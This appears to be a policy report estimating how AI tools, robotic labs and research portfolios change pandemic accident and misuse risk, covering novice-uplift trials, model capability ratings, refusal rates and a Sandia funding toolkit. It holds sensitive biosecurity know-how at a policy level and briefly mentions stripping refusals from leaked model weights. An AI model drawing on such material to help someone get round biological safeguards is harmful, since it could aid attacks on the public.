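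The American funding pause from 2014 to 2017 could be used to test the objection. If work moved abroad, American laboratories should have published fewer papers on the affected influenza and coronavirus experiments, and laboratories elsewhere should have published more, after allowing for publication delays and the growth of science in countries such as China. The CSET papers cover the right years, but Schuerger and colleagues report country shares only for the whole period and for all pathogens together. A proper test would have to separate the experiments that the pause covered and identify where each one took place, since a paper with American and Chinese authors could otherwise count as evidence for either side.

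## How do AI tools change the total risk?

AI tools can help more people do work that used to require years of training, and they can let each scientist run more experiments. They can also help people use published findings they could not have followed before. A census of laboratories would miss much of this, because a scientist who runs twice as many experiments still works in one laboratory, and someone who misuses a published paper may not work in a laboratory at all.

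These changes affect the risks of accidents and misuse differently. The risk of an accident grows roughly in proportion to the amount of dangerous work, measured in laboratory-years. The risk of misuse depends on how many people can cause serious harm and how many of them are willing to try.

### Ten times as many laboratories

In the earlier example, 30 laboratories each had a 0.01% chance of causing a serious event in a year, or about 0.3% together. Suppose AI tools made the work so much easier that 300 laboratories took it up. The average risk per laboratory would have to fall tenfold, to 0.001% a year, to keep the total at about 0.3%.

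To keep the total at 0.3%, the original 30 laboratories would have to become safer too. They already account for all of that risk, and 270 new laboratories at 0.001% each would raise the total to 0.57%.

The published accident rates come from laboratories where people did most of the work by hand. If accidents happen mainly when someone handles live material, a laboratory that handles it five times as often will have about five times the risk. An analyst who used the old rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year would miss the increase. With three times as many laboratories, each doing three times as many experiments, the risk per experiment would have to fall to one-ninth of its earlier value to keep the total risk the same.

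### Robot laboratories and a backlog of ideas

AI tools may speed up some stages of research more than others. If the tools produce hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck and a backlog of hypotheses builds up.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would limit the extra accident risk for a while, because a hypothesis poses no risk of accidental infection until someone tests it. Scientists would also have plenty of experiments ready to run once testing became cheaper.

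Robots can make laboratory work cheaper. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory carried them out in six months. The project reduced the cost of making a fluorescent protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People chose the goal and set the limits, and part of the largest improvement came from better materials that the human team introduced at the same time. In *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2026), Ginkgo's founders say that people still have to supply the right questions.

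These experiments used no living cells, so all 36,000 together carried less pandemic risk than one experiment with a dangerous influenza strain. They are more useful as a measure of speed. Outside customers can already use the same kind of equipment. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that Ginkgo opened a "cloud" laboratory in March 2026, where a customer describes an experiment in plain language and an AI agent quotes a price.

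AI can also write the robots' instructions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, on work that needs both biology and programming. Every agent did better than the median human expert on every task. In three laboratory checks, a robot following a script from one of OpenAI's models assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

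Automation could make some accidents less likely, since a robot can't catch a virus and spread it outside the laboratory. But people would still have to clean and repair the machines. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, points out that the small quantities used in an automated chemistry laboratory limit the damage from most accidents, but a small quantity of a living organism can multiply. The review also notes that laboratory safety has so far depended on trained people who are responsible for themselves and their colleagues. If software chooses the experiments, a laboratory needs another way to stop dangerous ones.

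Some evidence suggests that this change will be slow. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. This score may understate their ability, because a choice that differs from the laboratory's is not always worse. An industry survey cited by R&D World gives a similar impression. Of the 300 industry leaders who answered in spring 2026, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, but only 1% saw it doing so in the wet laboratory, where people or robots handle physical samples.

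### Who could cause harm, and who would try?

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of people able to carry one out, multiplied by the share who try and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. An AI tool can quickly increase the number of able people without changing the share who want to hurt anyone.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater danger comes from a few powerful actors, such as governments, or from many weak ones, such as amateurs. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. Power is very unequal, with many weak actors and a few strong ones.

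A simpler version with invented numbers shows how the length of the chain matters. Suppose ten strong actors each have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and 100,000 weak ones each have a 10% chance. The table shows how many would succeed if everyone tried once.

| Steps in the chain | Strong actors who succeed | Weak actors who succeed | Weak actors' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 2% |
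| 5 | 5.9 | 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 10 | 60% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 100 | 93% |

With six steps, nearly every success comes from a strong actor, even though weak ones are 10,000 times as numerous. Each step removed makes a weak actor ten times as likely to succeed but hardly helps a strong one. In the full model in *Who Should We Fear More*, too, a powerful actor is the most likely source of an attack until few steps remain, and then weaker actors quickly become more likely. Amateurs and disgruntled students, as a class, therefore account for most of the danger in the model only when an attack takes few steps, though Montague (2023) summarises the paper without that condition.

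When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what most actors can do, but making the other steps easier can still raise the risk considerably. Suppose a weak actor has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps and a 1% chance of completing the sixth. The chance of completing all six is about 0.03%. If AI made the first five certain and didn't help with the sixth, the chance of completing all six would rise 32-fold to 1%, and could go no higher.

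*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that someone engineers a virus to start an epidemic, counting only individuals and very small groups. It estimates that about 89,000 people could do so today. Its AI scenario assumes that future tools enable another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help with planning. The number of able people then rises to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

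In Righetti's model, the number of able people grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because the newly able people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. How likely either group is to try is very uncertain, because there have been few past attempts. The 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02 to 1.4% without the AI tools and 0.15 to 13% with them.

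Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% a year to 0.6%. They expected annual deaths to rise from 2,000 to 8,000 on average, while Righetti expected a rise from 2,000 to 14,000.

Righetti's extra 0.9 percentage points a year would equal the risk from about 9 to 90 more influenza laboratories, at the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. The comparison is rough, because an epidemic in Righetti's model may be much smaller than the pandemics Lipsitch and Inglesby considered. But if it is approximately right, AI could add as much to the total risk as a large expansion of research would, even if no new projects were funded.

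Righetti's figures leave out states and larger groups. Cassidy Nelson, who helped devise the risk-chain model, and Rebecca Hersman have since argued that the AI field pays too much attention to lone attackers and too little to states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes their argument with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. The argument fits the model, in which powerful actors are the most likely source of an attack while the chain is long. Including states and larger groups would raise the total, though AI might help them less because they already have experts.

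### Novices in a real laboratory

Righetti's AI scenario depends on whether the tools can enable people with little experience to do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped BSL-2 laboratory. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, with safety filters switched off. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy that isn't known to cause disease.

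Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, although chance could explain that difference. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

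So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The 95% interval extends to a success rate of about 17% with AI, nearly 11 percentage points above the rate without it, so the result doesn't rule out an increase as large as the one in Righetti's scenario. But the trial was also easier than the real work would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one project, so even passing every task would not have shown that a participant could make a dangerous virus alone.

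Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help. People with similar expertise reviewed Righetti's estimates, which is a reason to be cautious about those estimates too. However, overestimating the results of one trial does not show that these experts also overestimate the risk of an epidemic.

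One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) draws another explanation from the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes a computer and no manual skill. The original analysis found that 56 people with AI had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them (21%) had finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used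 them. Only 29 had used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

Bad advice from the models therefore probably caused some of the failures. The 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who noticed the right answer may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. A new trial might find a larger benefit, so the old one is weak evidence about the tools people use now.

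### Virology tests, company ratings and refusals

AI models do far better on written tests than novices using AI do in the laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, specialists scored 22% on average, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55 to 61% without human help. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that an OpenAI model from early 2025 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

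Novices with AI scored only about half as much as AI alone, so people can miss much of the information a model could give them, perhaps because they ask the wrong questions or fail to recognise the right answer. Trained scientists may miss less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, a trial of novices could leave out the people AI helps most.

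The same review cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. thinkingaides, in *Novice Uplift?*, notes that scores rose from 5% to 17%, so most of the answers were still wrong. Two earlier experiments in the review, by OpenAI and RAND, found no statistically significant improvement in planning attacks. Together with the laboratory trial, these results suggest that AI has helped novices more with analysis than with physical work.

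AI companies run their own tests before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could write a better plan for reconstructing one dangerous virus with the company's new model, Beam, than with the existing model Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but it limited this conclusion because of the small sample and an extreme result. Those are reasons to call the trial inconclusive, since a very small trial can miss a large effect.

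Other companies have reached more worrying conclusions. In its June 2026 system card (a report of test results) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, one level below the company's maximum, according to its November 2026 system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

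These ratings describe what a model could do, which may differ from what the company lets the public do with it. The Infobae news report *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) compares two versions of one OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions in a test of hazardous biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, refused 9.4%. Both have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so OpenAI changed the limits on answers without removing any knowledge.

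This arrangement lets approved scientists benefit while making misuse harder for everyone else. In the risk chain, it reduces the number of weak actors whom AI can help. It works as long as the company controls access and checks its customers well. It would not stop an approved scientist who wanted to do harm, or anyone who obtained the model's weights and removed its refusals.

### Findings that outlast their projects

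A laboratory stops adding accident risk when it finishes a project and destroys the samples, but its published findings can still be misused. Suppose a project has a 0.01% yearly chance of a serious accident for three years, and its results then bring a 0.001% yearly chance of misuse. The accident risk totals 0.03%, and the misuse risk over the next 50 years totals about 0.05%. If the number of people able to use the results doubled every ten years, and the yearly chance of misuse rose in proportion, the misuse risk would total about 0.3%, ten times the accident risk.

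A programme could therefore become more dangerous even if it never grew. If it produced ten such findings a year, there would be 100 after a decade and 200 after two, while the accident risk stayed the same. The misuse risk would probably grow more slowly than the number of findings, because an attacker needs only one adequate method and many findings overlap. New vaccines could also make old findings less dangerous.

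A reviewer who approves a project today has to guess who will be able to use its results decades from now. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the danger of a fact depends on who might misuse it. Publishing something that is easy to discover does little harm if the only likely attackers are a few experts, who probably know it already, but it can be risky if there are many unskilled attackers. AI could make a finding more dangerous long after a reviewer approved the project, by enabling many unskilled people to misuse it.

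The response to COVID-19 showed how fast research can spread. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) counted papers on the disease and its virus from the 18 months beginning in January 2020. The ten countries with the most papers included the United States, with about 52,000, and China, with about 19,000. Six of the ten, including China, Germany and France, scored zero out of 100 on an index of dual-use oversight. Those six accounted for about 45% of the ten countries' combined total, although a paper with authors in several countries may count more than once.

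Musunuri and colleagues stress that only a small fraction of this work was dangerous, but they worry that detailed laboratory protocols may allow more people to engineer viruses, whatever their training. Many authors also posted their work as preprints, before any journal could check it for dangerous details. AI would strengthen both concerns if it could fill the gaps in a protocol and explain it to a beginner.

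Published instructions have often been harder to use than they look. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* reported in 2011 that repeating a synthesis of poliovirus was slow and difficult even for virologists who knew the method. That argument is weaker now because two RAND scientists showed in December 2025 that commercial AI models could help with the trickiest stage of assembling the virus's genetic material, according to the Hindustan Times. But the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the newspaper that producing a deadly agent takes much more than putting genetic material into cells. An attacker would still need equipment, materials and the skill to correct failed experiments.

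AI also helps the people who develop treatments. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, laboratory tests showed signs that proteins based on the model's designs attached to five different targets, and redesigned antibodies kept their ability to attach. This is an early step towards a medicine. If such work eventually cut the deaths from an epidemic by two-thirds, expected deaths would fall by a third even if AI had doubled the chance of an epidemic. But a new drug needs clinical trials and factories, and an attack might come before it is ready.

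Musunuri and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by choosing safer research with similar benefits. They favour mRNA vaccines, which scientists can adapt quickly and which give attackers few useful insights. AI could make this choice easier if it speeds up the safer work as much as the dangerous work.

### Computational design under the 2026 policy

The U.S. government's 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it aims to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came from computational work and meets either of the policy's definitions. A scientist could therefore use AI to design a more transmissible virus without breaking the prohibition, but could not use federal money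 to make it.

Drawing the line here makes sense for preventing accidents, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It also protects much useful work, such as predicting which natural strains will escape a vaccine. The line is less convincing for preventing misuse. The policy's own definition of serious consequences includes the release of dangerous information, and a published design could qualify. Someone with private money, or in another country, could then try to make the agent.

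The policy says only that exempt computational work isn't prohibited, so such work might still need a review. But both of the policy's definitions cover research "with a biological agent", which suggests that work done entirely on a computer falls outside them. The agencies' guidance may settle this.

For the longer term, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. The policy describes this group in one sentence, without setting a deadline, listing members or giving it power to change the rules. The science office must review the whole policy at least every four years. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI's laboratory advice changed in important ways in little more than one year, so to be useful the group would need to recommend changes much more often than every four years.

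### Can project review keep pace?

Even if AI doesn't change how dangerous each project is, it could lead to more proposals than reviewers can read carefully. Suppose the new federal review body can handle 100 projects a year and receives 150. After two years, 100 projects would be waiting, and a new one would wait a year before its review began, longer than the 90-day target. The body might then hire more people, spend less time on each project or accept the delay.

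This number is invented, and growth may be slower. The body sees only projects that an agency is considering funding, so the size of the federal budget limits how many it reviews. AI could help scientists write twice as many applications without doubling the number of grants. University committees and agency staff would have to screen the extra applications first to identify the dangerous ones. An overloaded committee could miss a project that the review body would have stopped.

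A fixed number of audits would catch a smaller share of mistakes as the number of attestations grew. In the earlier example, auditing 5,000 of 20,000 negative attestations would find about a quarter of the mistakes. If the total grows to 100,000 and the body still audits 5,000, it will find only a twentieth of them. But a random sample of 5,000 would still let the government estimate how common mistakes are about as accurately as before, since accuracy depends mainly on the size of the sample.

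A bigger difficulty may arise after approval, because the university committee may check a project only once a year. A robotic laboratory working at the speed of the Ginkgo experiments would complete about 72,000 experiments between checks. The investigator is supposed to notice if the work becomes more dangerous, but may not look at each experiment before the robots run it. Reviewers could approve a range of experiments in advance and require the laboratory's software to stop before running any experiment outside it. The protection would then depend on how well they defined the range and tested the software.

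Controls on materials can reach, at least in part, people whom project review misses because they never apply for a grant. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to require companies to screen and record orders for synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Such a law would make one step of the risk chain harder for a lone attacker, whatever AI model the attacker used, and would not depend on reviewers judging research projects correctly.

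## How could a funder judge a whole portfolio at once?

A funder can judge projects together more easily than a university committee can, because it receives many proposals and can't fund them all. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that reviewers should therefore assess the benefits of a dangerous experiment by comparing two portfolios that cost the same, rather than by comparing the experiment with doing nothing. One portfolio includes the dangerous work, and the other spends that money on more of everything else, such as safer influenza research, surveillance and new treatments.

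If a dangerous experiment would bring 10 units of benefit, but the same money would bring 8 elsewhere, the experiment adds only 2 units, which the funder then weighs against the extra risk. If the money would bring 12 units elsewhere at no greater risk, the funder can reject the experiment without working out how dangerous it is. This helps when estimates of the danger differ by a factor of tens of millions.

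Supporters of risky research often say it may lead to discoveries nobody can foresee. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments funded in its place may do so too. A harder objection is that only the dangerous experiment can answer certain questions. The ferret experiments proved that a few mutations could let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and no safer study could have proved it. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this but saw no sign that the proof had changed anyone's preparations. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments.

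They also doubted that lists of dangerous mutations would help officials pick out threatening strains in nature. One mutation that appeared repeatedly in gain-of-function experiments on H5N1 was also found in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus. It caused concern but didn't make that virus more severe or better at spreading.

The money could have gone to other work in the same field. When the 2014 funding pause began, NIH had more than 250 active projects with influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles, and the pause affected 18 of them. However, a laboratory that specialises in ferret experiments might do worse work on vaccines, so the second portfolio could be less valuable than it looks.

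The comparison works best for a single question, such as whether to include one kind of research. A funder with 20 dangerous proposals could put together more than a million different portfolios, even before deciding which safety measures to pay for.

### The Sandia toolkit

A team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy research centre, wrote software called the Risk-Informed Funding Toolkit for judging a whole portfolio at once. Jones, DeMenno and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Risk Evaluation for Identification and Intervention in Dual Use Research of Concern*.

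The user first lists the proposed projects, with each one's cost and the laboratory that would do it. Experts then score each project's benefits and risks. The default categories are basic and applied research for benefits, and biosafety and biosecurity for risks. The user also lists possible safety measures, such as air filters or background checks, and enters what each would cost, who would pay and how much it would reduce each risk. A measure can protect a single project or every project in the building.

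The software then makes a series of yes-or-no choices about which projects to fund and which measures to buy. It calculates what is left of each funded project's risk as follows:

remaining risk = baseline risk × e^−(r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here e is about 2.718, and each r is the reduction from one safety measure. A measure with an r of 0.69 halves the remaining risk. Two such measures would lower a score of 8 to 4 and then to 2, so the second removes less than the first. Jones and colleagues chose this form to reflect the diminishing returns from adding safeguards.

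The software adds up the remaining risks of all the funded projects, separately for each type of risk. It looks for portfolios that keep these totals low and the total benefits high, under several conditions:

- no funded project's remaining risk may exceed a fixed ceiling
- the projects, and the safety measures the funder pays for, must fit the funder's budget
- each laboratory's spending on shared safety measures must fit its own budget
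- that spending must also stay within a set share of the grants the laboratory receives

No portfolio is best on every goal, since funding nothing gives the lowest risk but no benefit. The software instead produces a Pareto frontier, a set of portfolios that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters promising portfolios over many rounds and tends to keep the better ones, so it may miss some portfolios on the frontier. A user who knows how important each goal is can enter weights and get a single answer.

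The equations cap the risk of each project but not the total risk of a portfolio, which the software only minimises. However, a user can hide every portfolio whose total risk is above a level chosen with a slider. A funder could use the slider to apply a risk budget, but would have to decide on the budget without the software's help.

### Six proposals and $7 million

Jones and colleagues tested the toolkit on an imaginary agency with $7 million and six proposals. The proposals covered two bird flu viruses, H5N1 and H7N9, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common virus that can make infants seriously ill. For each virus, one proposal came from an advanced laboratory in an industrialised country and a cheaper one came from a typical laboratory in a developing country. The software found 25 portfolios. Jones and colleagues highlight one as an even balance of risk and benefit. It includes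 every proposal except the advanced laboratory's H7N9 proposal.

All six proposals together cost $6.35 million, so the agency could fund every one and still have $650,000 for safety measures. Its budget would therefore do little to limit the risk, and might even lead the agency to make more dangerous choices. The typical laboratory would do the H5N1 project for $750,000 instead of $2 million, with the same benefit scores, but its score for the risk of losing control of the virus is 8.70 instead of 3.48.

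In the test case, reviewers who took one project at a time would also miss that funding another project could make the existing ones safer, although the new project would add a risk of its own. The typical laboratory will spend up to 15% of its grants on shared safety measures, a share that Jones and colleagues consider optimistic. It could spend $75,000 with only the RSV grant but $277,500 with all three grants, and the cameras or security desk it bought would protect all three projects.

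A risk ceiling can have very different results depending on whether it applies to each project or to the portfolio's total risk. The table uses the advanced laboratory's baseline scores for the risk of releasing a virus into the environment, before any new safety measures. Each project's benefit is the sum of its benefit scores for treatments and diagnostic tests.

| Projects funded | Total benefit | Total risk score |
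|---|---|---|
| RSV | 3 | 1.90 |
| H7N9 | 4 | 3.02 |
| H5N1 | 6 | 5.68 |
| H7N9 and RSV | 7 | 4.92 |
| H5N1 and RSV | 9 | 7.59 |
| H5N1 and H7N9 | 10 | 8.70 |
| All three | 13 | 10.60 |

All three projects pass a risk ceiling of 6 per project, and their total risk is 10.60. If the ceiling of 6 applied to the total instead, the best choice would be H7N9 and RSV, which together bring more benefit than H5N1 alone at a lower risk. The number 6 is only an illustration, as is the ceiling on the total, which is not in the Sandia equations.

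The ceiling on total risk gives up 6 units of benefit to avoid 5.68 units of risk, so whether it is the better rule depends on how the funder values each. A stricter ceiling of 5 on each project would also have selected the H7N9 and RSV projects. But if the funder received ten proposals like the H7N9 one, all ten would pass that ceiling, with a total risk of about 30.

### Adding up expert scores

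The 10.60 is a sum of expert scores, not a probability. The scores come from BioRAM, an earlier Sandia method. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, BioRAM scores a situation against set criteria, weights each criterion and combines the results in an equation. CDC's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (2026), a guide to a spreadsheet that draws partly on BioRAM, warns that scores of this kind are ranked categories, so a score of 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2.

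A funder can use ranks to tell which of two projects is more dangerous, but not to add up the danger of several. Suppose the expected harms behind the scores for H5N1, H7N9 and RSV are 100, 10 and 1. H7N9 and RSV together then have an expected harm of 11, far less than H5N1 alone. If the harms are instead 100, 80 and 60, the pair has an expected harm of 140, more than H5N1 alone. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a funder needs better data to judge a portfolio than to rank its projects.

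The scores in the test case also look doubtful. RSV has a third of H5N1's score for every type of risk in both laboratories, implying that an accident with H5N1 would be only about three times as bad. Nearly all children catch RSV by the age of two, so the escape of an ordinary strain would change little, whereas an H5N1 strain that spread between people could kill millions. With a realistic ratio, H5N1 would account for almost all of the total risk, and a ceiling on each project's risk could also limit most of the danger. Jones and colleagues present the case as a demonstration and call some of its numbers notional, so the doubtful scores weaken the example more than the method.

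The method is unclear about how to count safety measures. Users are supposed to enter each measure's risk reduction on the same scale as the risk, but the equation uses it as an exponent. At the typical laboratory, the H5N1 project scores 6.89 for environmental release, and a $5,000 exhaust filter has an average reduction of 0.47. Subtracting one from the other gives 6.42, which would exceed a ceiling of 6. The equation gives 4.31, well below that ceiling. Jones and colleagues don't describe how to convert one scale to the other.

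An optimiser also does not account for anything the scores leave out. In the test case, gloves, goggles and gowns cost $25,000 each and reduce no risk, presumably because the experts scored only inhalation, environmental release and loss of control of the virus. Software that followed the equations would therefore not select them.

The model has a similar problem with benefits, which it adds up as if they never overlapped. Funding H5N1 research at both laboratories counts as 12 units of benefit, even if the second laboratory learns nothing new. Jones and colleagues could have applied diminishing returns to benefits, as they did to safety measures.

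The equations also have no term for time, so they count the risk from earlier grants only if the user enters those projects again. They cover a single funder, so they leave out any project that this funder rejects and another supports.

Finally, the software treats every score as exact. Jones and colleagues had worked out a version that allowed for uncertainty but had not yet built it. They also could not test the model against past incidents, because there were too few.

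### How far reviewers disagree

Treating scores as exact is more of a problem because experts often score the same project differently, as Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) found in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. In 2021, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students each assessed up to four real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer living things. In one project, insects would carry protective viruses to crops, and in another, bacteria made psilocybin, a psychedelic drug.

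Between eight and 11 experts rated the dual-use risk of each of four projects from 1 to 5. For two projects, their ratings covered four of the five values. The experts' ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. The average ratings for three of the projects were too close to tell apart statistically, so even a ranking would have been unreliable, though those three may have been about equally risky.

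The experts also chose from eight possible responses, ranging from extra training to stopping the project. They recommended about 2.4 of the eight on average. Two experts agreed on whether to recommend a given response about 60% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 58% expected if each had picked that many at random.

Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts would stop it, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24% chance of including no one who would stop it. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51%. Greene and colleagues point out that a panel without an early dissenter may become more confident as it talks, so the missing view might never come up.

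They also give reasons why real reviews may vary less. The experts in the study worked alone and could not question the applicants, and the projects were borderline cases. The competition excludes work that needs BSL-3 or BSL-4, so the study doesn't show how much the same experts would disagree about H5N1 research.

Even modest disagreement about a project's risk can change which portfolio looks best. If a second panel scored the advanced laboratory's H5N1 project at 4 instead of 5.68, H5N1 and RSV would fit under the total-risk ceiling of 6, and their combined benefit of 9 would exceed the 7 from H7N9 and RSV. An optimiser would also tend to choose projects whose risks the experts had underestimated, which is the same optimiser's curse that affects review panels.

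A funder can reduce this problem by having one panel score every proposal. If the panel is unusually strict, all the scores rise together, and the order of the projects may hardly change. But the panel's strictness would still affect how many projects fit under a ceiling on total risk. CDC suggests that institutions changing the weights in its tool consider whether reasonable alternatives would alter their decisions. A funder could do the same for a portfolio by running the model many times with different plausible scores. It could be fairly confident about projects selected or rejected in nearly every run, and the panel could spend its time on the rest.

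### What funders do now

No agency appears to have used the toolkit or a successor to it. Sandia developed it with internal research money and tested it only on the imaginary funder. Finding scores that a funder can meaningfully add up is much harder than comparing combinations of projects, so software may not be the main obstacle. A funder with six dangerous proposals has just 64 combinations to compare and could do most of the work in a spreadsheet.

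Some funders now have guidance based on the same idea as Lipsitch and Inglesby's comparison. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) with contributions from Lipsitch. Under this guidance, a funder asks whether a similar amount of money could bring the same public health benefits more safely, even if the safer work produced different scientific knowledge. Research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if no safer research could achieve the same ends.

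But under the guidance, funders should ask these questions about one proposal at a time, and only after they have shortlisted proposals on scientific merit. By then, they may already have rejected a safer proposal that belonged in the comparison. The guidance also has no step for adding up the risks of the proposals that pass.

CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio are among the signatories of NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, a pledge to review biosafety and biosecurity both before and after funding. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has also published its first biosecurity policy. In *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, Shallcross and Hebbeler describe common standards and risk assessments for all the research CEPI funds, but they mention no measure of the research's total risk. Common standards could still help measure total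 risk, because they would make assessments from different laboratories easier to compare.

NIH's 2025 search of its own grants may be the closest an agency has come to examining a whole portfolio of this research. According to Reason, almost none of the 40 suspended projects involved viruses, and a critic accused the staff responsible for virology grants of failing to report the dangerous ones. If the critic is right, a better method of adding up risks would not have helped, because the most dangerous projects were missing from the list. Random audits, which the 2026 policy allows, could help find unreported projects.

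## How could total risk be capped, priced or shared out?

A funder that can add up the risk of its projects still has to decide how much risk to accept, and its decision covers only its own grants. To control the total across many funders, a government could cap it directly, charge laboratories for the risk they create, allow the work only at a few sites, or issue permits that laboratories can trade.

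Total risk could be capped directly with a risk budget, such as a maximum 1% chance per decade that research causes a pandemic. No published proposal for pathogen research appears to give a number. *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research*, a 2024 task force report from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends international protocols and monitoring at every level of government, but none of its key recommendations limits total risk.

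Klotz comes closest to setting a limit, by naming totals that are too high. In 2019 Klotz called a 2.5% chance of a pandemic over five years "much too high", and in 2015 rejected even a 0.03% chance of an escape over ten years. If an escape has a one in ten chance of starting a pandemic, that 0.03% becomes a 0.003% chance of a pandemic. A single laboratory with a yearly pandemic risk of 0.01% would reach that total in less than four months. A limit that satisfied Klotz would therefore be close to a ban, unless laboratories became far safer than most estimates suggest they are. The design below is hypothetical, and its 1% is only a convenient figure.

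### Designing a risk budget

A limit of 1% pandemic risk per decade would allow about 100 laboratory-years at 0.01% each, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That is enough for ten laboratories working throughout the decade. At 0.1%, the high end, it would allow only ten laboratory-years, or one laboratory. At Klotz's 2019 rate, the 14 institutions in that study would reach the decade's limit in about two years. At Fouchier's rate, the limit would allow more than 300 million laboratory-years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a worldwide estimate equivalent to between 0.16% and 7.7% per decade, so the risk from existing research might be well within the limit or nearly eight times the limit.

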